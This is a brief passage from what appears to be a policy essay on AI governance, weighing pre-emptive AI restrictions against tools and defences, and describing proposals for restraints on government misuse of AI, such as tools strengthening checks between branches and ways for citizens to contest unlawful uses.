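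Costly restrictions fail the test, so acting without waiting for a trigger makes sense for tools and defences but rarely for restrictions. IFP would avoid creating any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Chan and colleagues would also prepare restraints on the government, such as AI tools that strengthen checks between its branches and ways for citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. These restraints also take years to prepare, and a legislature is unlikely to add them during an emergency.
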